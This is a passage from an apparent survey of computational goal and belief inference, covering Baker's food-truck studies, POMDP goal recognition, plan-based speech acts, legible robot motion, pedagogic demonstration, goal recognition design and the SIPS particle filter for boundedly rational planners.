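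In an example with invented numbers, the student's favourite truck is worth 20 to him. The Korean truck is worth 10 if it isn't his favourite, and any other truck is worth nothing. The Korean truck is 2 steps from his office, and the place where he can first see the far spot is 6 steps from his office. From there, the far truck is another 2 steps and the Korean truck is 4 steps back. If he expects a particular truck in the far spot, he gives it a probability of 0.8 and each alternative 0.1.

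Going straight to the Korean truck is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to a student who prefers Mexican food. If he expects the Mexican truck in the far spot, going to look is worth 0.8 × (20 − 8) = 9.6, because any other discovery sends him back to the Korean truck for a net value of zero. If he expects the Lebanese truck, going to look is worth only 1.2. With β = 0.5, he goes to look with probability 0.69 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. The table starts from equal priors on six combinations:

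| Favourite truck | Truck he expects in the far spot | After he walks past the Korean truck to look | After he sees the Lebanese truck and turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.47 | below 0.01 |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| Korean | Mexican | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Korean | Lebanese | 0.01 | 0.02 |

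The student walked past the Korean truck, so he probably expected to find his favourite behind the building, but the walk doesn't show which truck that was. The first two combinations predict the walk equally well, so they remain equally probable.

Turning back breaks the tie, because a student who wanted Lebanese food would almost certainly have eaten it. Once the observer knows that he wanted Mexican food, the earlier walk makes sense only if he expected the Mexican truck, so the probability of that belief rises to 0.93. The observer thus infers the student's initial belief from an action he took after learning it was false.

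If the far spot had been empty, the student would have turned back whichever truck he had hoped for, and the first two combinations would have stayed at 0.47 each. Likewise, when the spot was empty, people did not rate the Mexican truck above the Lebanese one, either as the student's desire or as his expectation.

### What observers inferred

In the first experiment of the 2017 paper, 16 people from an MIT subject pool watched 78 animations that varied the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path. They rated how much the student liked each truck and his initial belief about what was in the far spot. The analysis excluded five animations in which the student took an unnecessarily long route to look, because no belief or desire could justify it.

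In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw 19 paths but not the food carts. They knew that the actor preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. They judged which cart stood in which of three places.

Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. One assumes that the actor always knows where the trucks are, so he can't have a false belief. Another assumes that walking costs nothing. The third has no mental states at all and predicts the ratings from the actor's movements towards or away from each place. The table shows correlations with people's average ratings, using cross-validation:

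| Model | Desires (first experiment) | Beliefs (first experiment) | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| No false beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The first two simpler models fail at inferring the student's beliefs. One assumes he always knows where the trucks are, so it can only attribute true beliefs to him. The other assumes walking is free, so he loses nothing by looking behind the building, and his looking reveals little about what he expected to find there. Both models still infer desires fairly well, since the truck where someone ends up is usually one he likes.

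In the first experiment, the motion model predicted people's belief ratings as well as the full model did, which is the weakest point in the case for the full model. But the motion model relied more on fitting to people's ratings, with 10 fitted weights, five for desires and five for beliefs. Most of its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside each, so it roughly separated paths that suggest a belief from paths that don't. For the second experiment, the researchers had to fit 48 new weights to only 114 average ratings, and the motion model still did much worse than the full model. The full model used the same account of seeing, believing and planning in both experiments, although the researchers adjusted β.

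The 0.91 correlation for desires is less impressive than it looks, because it comes mainly from differences among seven types of animation, such as "goes to look, then returns to the near truck". Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual animations had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.07). Those ratings hardly varied within a type, so there was little left for the model to explain.

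The 2011 paper reports similar correlations, 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, but these are probably not independent confirmation. Both papers describe the same number of participants and the same 78 animations, so they seem to report one experiment. The 2011 analysis used only the 54 animations that showed a complete path and included the unjustifiable detours, which produced most of the largest errors.

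### Why beliefs are harder to predict

In the 2011 paper, Baker and colleagues offer an explanation for the weaker results on beliefs. When a woman wants a drink, her hand moves towards the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it. The observer has to infer her belief from her desire and effort together, so an error in either one can make the inferred belief less accurate.

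Inferences about beliefs also depend more on the details of the scene than inferences about desires do. In the invented example, a student who prefers Mexican food should go to look only if he thinks the chance of finding the truck is above 0.67. If a longer building made him walk two more steps to see the far spot, he would have to think the chance was above 0.86. The same walk would then be evidence of a much firmer belief, but of the same order of preferences. People's ratings of belief varied with such details, and within each type of story the full model's predictions varied three times as much for beliefs as for desires.

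A later test complicates this explanation. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) compared the original ratings with the inferences of a system in which a language model reads the instructions and pictures and writes the POMDP, and a separate program does the Bayesian inference. The system's inferences correlated with people's ratings at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. It matched the hand-built model on beliefs but did worse on desires, so the gap between belief and desire correlations may depend partly on how the researchers set up the model.

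The same test shows how much the inference step matters. When the language model did the inference itself from the POMDP it had written, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model that worked from the instructions and pictures alone, reached 0.52 and 0.45. Newer models may do better.

### Learning about the world by watching someone

The second food-cart experiment reverses the usual problem, because the observer knows the actor's preferences and infers the state of the world. In one path, the actor looks at the north spot, goes on to the west spot, then returns to the north and eats there. He must have seen the Burmese cart first and gone on hoping to find the Afghan one. If the west spot had held the Colombian cart, he would have known that the Afghan cart was in the east and gone to try it. He turned back instead, so the Afghan cart must have been in the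 west but closed. People overwhelmingly gave this answer, and so did the model.

This is useful to an observer who has goals of their own. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a treasure hunt in which a player may have to find out which of several wizards holds an amulet. Another player already knows, but may be after a different treasure. At each step, the first player can either watch the other player move, for a small penalty, or make a move, for a larger one. The model infers the other player's goal from the path so far, simulates their possible next moves, and keeps watching only while doing so would lower its expected total penalty.

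The researchers recruited 222 people to play across 54 versions of the game. The number of steps people spent watching had a correlation of 0.83 with the model's, about the same as the correlation between two halves of the participants (0.80). On one map people watched for 2.9 steps on average, but for 7 when the researchers added two more wizards, which made the other player's path harder to read. When the other player was heading for a treasure that needed no amulet, people stopped after about four steps.

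But the treasure hunt doesn't test whether observers can infer a person's belief and the state of the world at once, because the players knew that the person they watched was fully informed. If that person could be wrong, a walk towards a wizard would show only where they thought the amulet was.

### A planner for actors who have to search

Ramírez and Geffner's *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011) extends their planning method to actors who can't see everything. Their earlier formula compares the costs of two fixed plans, but someone who is searching can't follow a fixed plan because their next action depends on what they find. The program therefore uses a POMDP planner to compute the expected cost of each goal from each possible belief. It then uses the Boltzmann rule to simulate up to 10,000 attempts at each goal. The likelihood is the share of those attempts that contain the observed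 actions in the right order.

In their example, a man is looking for item A, item B or both in three drawers. Item A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and in drawer 2 with probability 0.4. Item B is most likely in drawer 2 (0.6) or drawer 3 (0.3). When he looks in the right drawer, he overlooks the item a fifth of the time. The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again.

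His beliefs explain why he returns to drawer 1. If he wants A and doesn't see it in drawer 1, his probability that it is there falls from 0.60 to 0.23, so he tries drawer 2. If he doesn't see it there either, his probability for drawer 1 goes back up to 0.60, so he looks there again. Someone who wanted B would have started with drawer 2. Because the program allows for noisy choices and for actions the observer missed, it raises the probability that he wants only A moderately, from 0.40 to 0.53, and lowers the probability that he wants only B from 0.40 to 0.31.

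Ramírez and Geffner tested the program on the drawers and on a kitchen with five possible dishes. When the observer saw 30 percent of the actions, the true goal was among the most likely ones 77 percent of the time for the drawers and 73 percent for the kitchen. With 70 percent of the actions, the figures rose to 93 and 95 percent. The simulated actors used the same planner as the observer, so these results apply to an observer with the right model of the actor.

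The observer must also know what the actor believed at the start. The man in the example may be unlucky, but he starts with the probabilities the observer assumes. The student with the false belief about the Mexican truck doesn't fit this version. Ramírez and Geffner explain how to include him by computing a probability for each pairing of a possible initial belief with a possible goal, but they didn't test this. They leave open the harder case in which the actor's whole model of the situation differs from the observer's.

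### An odd desire or a mistaken belief

Sometimes the actions fit more than one explanation equally well, and more calculation won't show which is right. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) reports an experiment in which people saw a man end up at a donut shop although another branch of the same chain was closer to where he started. Of the 31 people who wrote explanations, some thought he didn't know about the closer shop. Others thought he preferred the farther one, or that he was on his way to a vegetarian café and gave in to temptation.

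Background knowledge changed people's answers. In another experiment, 120 people saw similar paths, but they knew that the actor had accurate information and had already watched two trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated explanations about temptation highest. Another trip could also separate the first two explanations. If the man walks past the closer shop while it is open and still goes to the farther one, ignorance no longer explains his choice.

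The strength of a belief can be as hard to infer as its content. In the invented example, a truck worth 20 justifies the walk only if the chance of finding it is above 0.67. If the Mexican truck were worth 50 to the student, a chance of 0.19 would be enough. The same walk could therefore come from a confident student with ordinary tastes or a doubtful one with a craving. The doubtful student would not be mistaken, because he knew the truck probably wouldn't be there. Baker and colleagues made the same point in 2011 with Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have needed a book so badly that he came just in case. The second explanation becomes more plausible if he comes at midnight on a Saturday.

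*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer record to look for false beliefs. Its neural network compares a person's usual destinations with recent ones, because someone who stops visiting a favourite place may think it has closed. But the person may also have grown tired of it. The method can leave out that possibility only because the simulated people in its training data have fixed preferences.

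### What an assistant should do about a false belief

An assistant that watched the student walk around the building might conclude that his goal was to reach the far parking spot, and show him a shortcut. He would arrive sooner at a truck he doesn't want. If the assistant later saw him eat Korean food and recommended it from then on, it would be recommending his second choice.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, found the second error in programs that rely on a language model's own reasoning. In their version of the task, someone walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes back to a Chinese one. GPT-4o had to divide its confidence among 20 possible preferences. The correct one was that the person likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. A program that used GPT-4o's estimates of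 each action's probability in an explicit Bayesian calculation gave this preference 48 percent, while GPT-4o gave it 1 percent when answering directly. With two other prompting methods, GPT-4o became more confident that the person preferred Chinese food, because that was what they finally ate.

An assistant can often help before it knows exactly what the person wants. When the student passes the Korean truck, the Mexican and Lebanese explanations are still equally likely. The assistant can tell him then that the Lebanese truck is behind the building today. He can carry on if he wants Lebanese food, or turn back at once and save eight steps if he wants Mexican. The assistant also learns from his reaction which he wanted. Similarly, an assistant can tell Harold that the library is closed, and he can ignore the message if he is only returning a book to the night drop box.

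People can also be wrong about how their own actions work, and telling them a single fact may not correct the mistake. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy (2018) infers what a user thinks each action does, assuming that actions that look bad may be nearly optimal given how the user thinks the rules work. If a driver steers the wrong way because they have the controls backwards, the assistant should go by where they thought the car would turn. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, this gave more accurate estimates of what users intended. The method doesn't cover people who understand the rules but plan badly.

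An assistant can also be too quick to assume false beliefs. It can then attribute any choice it finds strange to a mistaken belief, even when a student walks over to check for the Mexican truck knowing it probably isn't there. Telling him what is behind the building leaves the decision to him, but if the assistant orders him Korean food to save him the trip and has guessed wrong, he doesn't get the lunch he wanted.

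## The station clerk and the robot arm: recognition when the actor wants to be understood

The student who walked around the building for his lunch wasn't trying to communicate, so an observer could infer his goal only from his route. A traveller at a station's information desk speaks because she wants the clerk to work out what she needs, and she chooses her words to make that easy.

### From a question to a gate number

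In 1980, James Allen and Raymond Perrault described a program that acts as a station clerk. A traveller asks when the Montreal train leaves, and the program answers "3:15 at gate 7", although she asked only for the time.

The program treats speaking as a kind of action. Allen and Perrault's *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, a short paper from the year before, starts from the point that all actions have effects on the world. A question has effects too, so it can be a step in a plan, just like buying a ticket. The clerk expects travellers to have one of two plans, boarding a train or meeting one. A traveller has to be at the departure gate at the departure time to board, or at the arrival gate at the arrival time to meet someone.

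The clerk reasons from the question towards one of these plans:

1. She asked for the departure time, so she wants the clerk to tell her.
2. If he tells her, she will know the time, so she wants to know it.
3. People who want to know when a train leaves often need to be there when it does, so she probably wants to be at the train at that time.
4. Being there at that time is a condition of boarding, so she probably wants to board.

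Each step is a plausible guess, but many others are possible. To limit them, the clerk also reasons in the opposite direction, from the two expected plans to their conditions, until the two lines of reasoning meet, here at the third step. The plan to meet a train doesn't connect, because it requires an arrival time. The program scores each partial explanation, lowering the score if, for example, the traveller would be trying to achieve something that is already true. The scores are based on rules of thumb and are not probabilities.

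Once the clerk has inferred the traveller's plan, he looks for obstacles, meaning things she needs and can't easily get without help. To board the train, she needs to know when and where it leaves. She has asked about the time, and nothing suggests that she knows the place, so he tells her both. If another traveller says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?", the clerk gives just the gate, because this traveller already knows the time.

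The rule that Horvitz used for LookOut shows why the extra information is worth giving. Suppose, with invented figures, that being told the gate wastes one second for a traveller who already knows it and saves two minutes for one who would otherwise have to queue again. The clerk should then mention the gate whenever the chance that the traveller doesn't know it is above 1 / (1 + 120), or about 0.8 percent.

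Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982) argue in *Beyond question answering* that people expect this kind of help from any system that answers questions. A driver who asks where the nearest service station is may be better off hearing that it's closed than hearing its address.

### Keyhole and intended recognition

In a 1981 report, Cohen, Perrault and Allen also distinguished keyhole recognition from intended recognition. The robot that watched Alice make breakfast was doing keyhole recognition. The clerk is doing intended recognition, because the traveller wants him to infer her plan and expects him to realise that she wants this.

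*A Plan-based Theory of Speech Acts* illustrates the second kind with the remark "My toe is turning blue." It communicates a request to get off the speaker's toe only if the hearer understands that the speaker meant it to have that effect. If the hearer happens to shift his weight, the toe is free, but he hasn't understood a request.

A hearer can draw stronger conclusions when the speaker wants to be understood. The traveller who asked about the Montreal train might be settling a bet about the timetable. Someone watching through a keyhole as she studied the departures board could rule this out only by judging that such bets are rare. The clerk can also reason that if she had needed him to know about the bet, she would have mentioned it, because she couldn't expect him to guess. He can therefore consider only plans that she could expect him to find from what they both know, and treat what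 she left out as evidence.

This reasoning covers only what the speaker wanted the hearer to grasp. The traveller wanted the clerk to see that she needed the time, but may not have thought about the gate at all. The clerk infers that she needs to know the gate by thinking through her trip, as a keyhole observer would. If her question fits two plans equally well, she can't have expected him to pick the right one, so he should ask. An assistant that hears an instruction while watching the speaker work has evidence from both what the speaker meant to convey and what the speaker is doing.

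### A straight reach and a curved one

An actor can also choose its movements for an observer's benefit. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) consider a robot arm reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. A person working beside it wants to know early which object it is reaching for, perhaps to pick up the other.

They separate two properties of the arm's path that people easily confuse. A path is *predictable* if it is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Assuming the observer expects efficiency, the score of a path ξ with cost C(ξ) is

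Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

so the most predictable path is the cheapest one.

A path is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early. Suppose the arm started at S and has reached Q. V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to goal G. The observer's probability for G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the arm has, so it cancels out. What remains is P(G) × exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)), which means that a goal becomes more probable the closer the arm gets to it. The legibility of the whole path is a weighted average, over the duration T of the movement, of the probability given to the true goal G*:

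Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is T − t, so a clue near the start counts for more than one near the end.

Here is an example with invented distances. Object A is 12 units in front of the arm and 3 to the left, and object B is 12 in front and 3 to the right. The arm is reaching for A, the cost is the length of the path, and both goals are equally likely at the start. The arm can go straight to A, or it can pass through a point 6 units ahead and either 4 or 10 to the left, spending half the time on each leg.

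| Path to A | Length | Predictability, relative to the straight path | P(A) a quarter of the way through | P(A) halfway | Legibility (from three points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 12.4 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Slight bend, 4 to the left | 13.3 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Wide bend, 10 to the left | 20.9 | 0.0002 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The last column uses the probabilities at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The straight path is the most predictable but the least legible, because at first it brings the arm almost as close to B as to its goal. The slight bend is 7 percent longer, but the observer can infer more from it because an arm reaching for B would have little reason to go that way. If B were on the other side of the room, a straight path would be both predictable and legible.

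Dragan and her colleagues tested this with videos of a dot, a person and a robot reaching for one of two objects. They measured legibility by asking viewers to stop the video as soon as they were confident about the target. To measure predictability, they told viewers the target first and then asked how well the motion matched their expectations. The results supported their main claim that legibility and predictability can contradict each other. In a 2015 experiment, 18 people had to work out a robot's goal and carry out a matching action. Legible motion made the collaboration more fluent.

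The formula also applies to Berkovitz and Parush's experiment, in which people recognised an arm's target fastest when the arm kept farthest from the other target. An observer who reasons from costs should also be fastest in that case, because the detour lets them tell the two goals apart sooner. So that finding by itself is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that people reason from costs, although memory for earlier paths still explained the response times better.

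The bottom row of the table shows a flaw in the formula. The wide bend is nearly 70 percent longer than the straight path, yet it has the highest legibility score. The cost of the path so far cancels out, so the formula doesn't account for wasted effort that a real observer would notice. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had a program make paths more legible while limiting how surprising they could be. In studies with novice users, legibility rose within this limit. Beyond it, people found the motion confusing and were much less confident that they knew what the robot intended. Someone who sees an arm swing far out to the left may well suspect that it is reaching for a third object.

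Later methods let a designer choose a point between the two extremes. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) does this with a generative model. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers paths meant to hide a goal as well as those meant to reveal it, and deals with several observers, some of whom may see only part of the motion.

### Legible plans from an ordinary planner

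An arm moves through continuous space, but a delivery robot's plan is a list of separate actions. Persiani and Hellström (2026; first presented in 2021), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, carry the idea over to such plans without building a special planner. Their program works in three stages:

1. A standard planner produces up to 200 different plans for the robot's goal.
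2. The program translates each plan into the observer's view of the situation, which may leave out things the robot knows.
3. For each plan, it estimates how well the observer could identify the goal after one action, after two, and so on, and averages the results. It subtracts a penalty for length, γ times the number of actions, and picks the plan with the best total.

The second stage matters because a plan has to be legible to someone who may have a different map. In their example, a robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a screen. The robot's sensors show obstacles missing from the commander's map. The most legible route crosses some of these obstacles, which takes effort, but it keeps the robot away from the other rooms where the commander might think it is heading.

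Persiani and Hellström tested the program on nine standard kinds of planning problem with four candidate goals each. The table gives the legibility and length of the chosen plan as multiples of those of the cheapest plan, when the observer sees every action:

| Problem | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
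| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Ferry crossings | 1.58 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Student on a campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, the program could keep raising legibility by repeating loops of actions, so the block plans grew to six times the necessary length. On the campus problems, a tenth more effort was enough for almost all the gain in legibility. On the intrusion problems, legibility could improve only if the observer missed some actions. Because the tasks differ in this way, a designer can't set one penalty that suits them all.

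These scores come from the same recogniser that chose the plans, and no people took part, so they don't show that anyone would identify the goals sooner. The recogniser also can't separate two goals whose shortest routes both include the observed steps, because it compares the lowest-cost plan containing the observed actions with the lowest-cost plan overall. Ramírez and Geffner rejected this comparison for that reason when they inferred goals from planner costs. The recogniser would give a robot no credit for heading straight up, though a person would probably find the move informative.

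An assistant can use legible motion even when it has no goal of its own. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) concerns robots that share control with a user and must infer the user's goal. The robot moves to reveal the goal it has inferred, and shows how confident it is by how much control it takes. A user who sees the arm drifting towards the wrong cup can correct it before it gets there.

### Showing how versus simply doing

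People change their behaviour for observers without being taught to make it legible. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner washes their hands afterwards without fuss, but someone teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees them do it.

Their model has three layers. The first is a person doing the task, who chooses by the Boltzmann rule. The second is an observer who watches this person and infers the reward function R from the path j, using Bayes' rule. The third is a person showing the task, who chooses a path by how well it would inform that observer:

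P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α

The sum runs over all the paths j′ that the teacher could take. At α = 0 the teacher picks a path at random, and as α grows the teacher becomes more likely to choose the most informative one. The same reasoning explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2, from which a learner could infer that the concept is just the number two.

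In the first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three marked goals on a grid. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The second group's bonus depended on how well a partner, who didn't know the goal, did after seeing their path. For two of the goals, the second group entered from the side that best distinguished the goal from the alternatives on 61 percent of trials, compared with 35 percent for the first group. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but the second group swerved more often on the way, perhaps to make their final approach look more direct.

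The second experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour could be safe or cost points, and the learner had to find out which. People who were simply doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it walked over several kinds of safe tile and stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available. They also revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those simply doing the task. People therefore also make the kind of loops that Persiani and Hellström's program discovered, though in moderation.

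Ho and his colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the person is just doing the task. The algorithm recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing, even though its assumption was wrong for the people who were showing.

### Mistaking a performer for a teacher

An observer learns more from each movement if they know the actor is trying to show their goal and not just reach it. Take a simplified grid with two goals and β = 1. Goal X is directly to the right of the start, and goal Y is up and to the right. Someone simply going to Y is equally likely to step up or right first. Someone simply going to X steps right first with probability 0.88, because a step up would waste two moves.

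If the actor steps right, an observer who assumes that the actor is just doing the task gives X a probability of 0.64. An observer who assumes that the actor is showing the goal, with α = 4, gives X a probability of 0.96, because an actor who wanted to show Y would almost certainly have stepped up. The clerk reasons in the same way from what the traveller left unsaid.

The observer may be wrong about which kind of actor this is, and the two possible errors have different results:

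| What the actor is doing | What the observer assumes | Observer's probability for X after a step right | How often the goal is really X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing | Doing | 0.64 | 64% |
| Showing | Showing | 0.96 | 96% |
| Showing | Doing | 0.64 | 96% |
| Doing | Showing | 0.96 | 64% |

In the third row, the observer is too cautious and may wait for evidence it doesn't need. In the fourth, an assistant that acts once it is 90 percent sure would help with the wrong goal more than a third of the time.

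Milli and Dragan proved a general version of this in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). They call a person literal if they just pursue the objective and pedagogic if they try to teach it to the robot. A robot is literal or pedagogic depending on which kind of person it assumes it is working with. They model learning as a game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff, and show that a pedagogic robot with a literal person does worse than a literal robot with a pedagogic person.

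The argument starts with a literal person correctly matched with a literal robot. Replacing the robot with one that expects teaching can't improve the result, because the literal robot was already making the best use of what a literal person does. Replacing the person with a teacher while keeping the literal robot can't make the result worse, because the teacher chooses whatever demonstration helps that robot most. The second mismatch is therefore at least as good as the first. Ho's second experiment had this second mismatch, since the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm took people literally while they were teaching.

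The proof depends on a teacher who knows how the robot will interpret each demonstration. A person who exaggerates too much, like the arm that swings too wide, could teach a literal robot less than someone who just did the task. Real teachers are also less systematic than the ideal one. In Ho's first experiment, people trying to show the goal took the more informative approach only 61 percent of the time, whereas the teacher in the example above steps up to show Y 96 percent of the time. A robot that expected the ideal teacher would be overconfident even with people doing their best to teach it. When a robot can't tell whether someone is teaching, taking them literally is safer.

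### Changing the room instead of the actor

All these methods need an actor who is willing to help. In 2014, Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas proposed goal recognition design, in which the designer alters the environment before anyone enters it, so that even an actor who ignores the observer has to reveal the goal early.

Their measure is *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an actor can take along an optimal route to one goal while staying on an optimal route to another. It uses the worst case because the actor may pick the most ambiguous of several equally good routes, by chance or to hide its goal. The designer tries to minimize this number without lengthening the optimal route to any goal.

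Suppose passengers enter an airport hall that we can treat as a grid. Gate A is five squares ahead and two to the left, and gate B is five ahead and two to the right, so each is seven steps away. A passenger can walk straight ahead for five steps without revealing which gate they want, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 5. The designer can lower it by blocking one square:

| Square blocked | Worst-case distinctiveness | Shortest route to either gate |
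|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 |
| Third square ahead | 2 | 7 |
| First square ahead | 0 | 7 |

With the first square blocked, passengers have to turn left or right at once, and nobody walks farther than before. In a larger building, the designer can find the number with an ordinary planner. The planner plans for two imaginary actors, one for each goal, and counts each step they take together as slightly shorter than a step taken apart. The joint plan with the smallest total length then keeps them together as long as possible.

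The guarantee holds only for passengers who take a shortest route. Someone who wants gate B might step left by mistake and turn back, which adds two steps. How much the observer can infer from that step depends on β, as with the actor at the junction, although the measure is zero for every β. A passenger can still deliberately mislead the observer, but now only by taking extra steps.

The designer also has to know all the places people might be going. Suppose there is a café five squares straight ahead. With the first square blocked, its customers have to walk seven steps instead of five, and the observer will mistake their first step around the barrier for a choice of gate. A designer who knew about the café would have done better to run ropes along both sides of the middle aisle. Passengers for the gates would then have to turn at the entrance, café customers would go straight ahead, and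 every route would be as short as it was without barriers.

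## Doors, keys and gems: inferring goals from plans that fail

Rearranging an airport hall helps an observer infer passengers' goals only if the passengers plan their routes well, and people often don't. They lock themselves out because they didn't think about their keys, or reach the bus stop before turning back for them. The methods described so far handle such mistakes poorly because they assume the actor knows the best way to the goal and departs from it only through random slips.

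Treating each wrong step as a separate slip is a poor way to explain a bad plan. If an actor slips on 5 percent of steps, the chance of five wrong steps in a row is 0.05⁵, about 3 in 10 million, so an observer who sees them will favour any goal that makes them sensible. But the actor may have made only one mistake, in choosing the plan, and then followed it for five steps.

The problem is worse when the actor can't undo the mistake. In a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, the actor moves through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once. Suppose the blue gem is behind two doors, the actor has one key, and two more keys are behind a third door. The actor can reach the gem by opening the third door first, but not if it uses its key on the first door to the gem. The Boltzmann rule gives that mistake zero probability for an actor who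 wants the blue gem, because the gem can't be reached afterwards. An observer who sees the mistake therefore rules out the blue gem, even when it is the actor's true goal.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modeled mistakes as part of planning instead. They wanted machines that could help a person whose plan is going wrong, without taking the failure as evidence that the person never wanted the goal.

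### An actor who stops searching too soon

Their actor is *boundedly rational*, meaning that it tries to plan efficiently but can do only so much thinking. Unlike the student looking for lunch, it can see the whole scene. It fails because it doesn't look far enough ahead. The model works as follows:

1. The actor has a goal g, drawn from the goal prior.
2. If it has no plan for its next step, it draws a search budget, η, which is the number of states it will examine before it stops.
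3. It searches from where it is. Each state s has an estimated total cost f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g), where c(s) is the cost of getting to s and h(s, g) is a rough guess at the cost from there to the goal. The actor examines s next with probability proportional to exp(−f(s, g)/γ).
4. When it reaches the goal or the budget runs out, it adopts the path to the last state it examined and starts to follow it.
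5. When that path ends, or something unexpected happens, it goes back to step 2.

Here γ sets how random the search is. At the researchers' usual value of 0.1, the actor is about 22,000 times less likely to examine a state whose estimate is one step worse. Most mistakes therefore come from stopping early or from the rough guess. In the maze, the guess is the distance to the gem ignoring doors, which draws the actor towards doors it can't open yet.

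The search budget follows a negative binomial distribution. After each state, the actor draws "continue" with probability q and "stop" otherwise, and the search ends on the r-th "stop". With r = 2 and q = 0.95, the actor examines 38 states on average, and very short and very long searches are both unlikely.

### Tracking goals and plans together

The actor might have far too many combinations of goal and partial plan for the observer to list, so *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS) uses a particle filter. The filter keeps a weighted sample of hypotheses, called particles, and updates their weights as observations arrive. Each particle is one guess at the goal and the plan so far.

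1. Draw a set of particles from the goal prior, all with equal weight and no plan yet.
2. When a new observation arrives, move each particle forward one step. If its plan has run out, run the actor's limited search to extend it.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation if that particle were right. The observer allows for some error in what it sees, so a near miss keeps a little weight.
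4. If a few particles hold nearly all the weight, draw a new set, copying the heavy ones and dropping the light ones.
5. Try changing some of them, either by switching to a goal near the actor's current position or by going back to where a plan departed from the observations and planning again. This can restore a goal that the observer had dropped.
6. The probability of a goal is its share of the total weight.

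An observer that uses the Boltzmann rule has to work out the value of each action for every goal before it can interpret the first step. SIPS searches only when a particle's plan runs out, so a plan that covers the next ten steps needs no further search during those steps.

### One key, the wrong door

In one of the researchers' scenes, the actor picks up a key and walks past the door that leads to the red gem. It ignores two more keys that it needs, at the bottom of the maze, and at step 19 turns towards the first of the doors that guard the blue gem. At step 21 it uses its key there and gets stuck.

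SIPS gave the three gems similar probabilities when the actor picked up the key, and dropped red once the actor had passed that door. By step 19, it rated blue most likely. An assistant would then have had two steps to warn the actor.

A partly invented example shows how the filter reaches this result. Each gem has 30 particles, the number the researchers used in this scene, and an actor has to examine 30 states to discover that it needs the other keys. With the budget described above, the actor stops searching before then 46 percent of the time, so about 14 of the 30 blue particles plan to open the door. One yellow particle also does, after a stray search, and no red ones do. When the door opens, those 15 particles take nearly all the weight, because a particle that puts the actor one square from its real position keeps only about a 3,000th of its weight. Blue gets 14/15 of the total, or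 0.93.

The researchers' Boltzmann observer inferred red. It valued a gem n steps away at 0.9ⁿ and an unreachable gem at zero, so it never ruled out a goal, but distant gems had very little influence on the actions it predicted. With β = 5, the odds that an actor who wants a gem 10 steps away will step towards it rather than away from it are about 1.4 to 1. For a gem 30 steps away, they are only 1.05 to 1. A step towards both gems therefore counts as evidence for the nearer one. Once the actor had spent its key, no gem was reachable, so all actions had equal value and the goal probabilities stopped changing.

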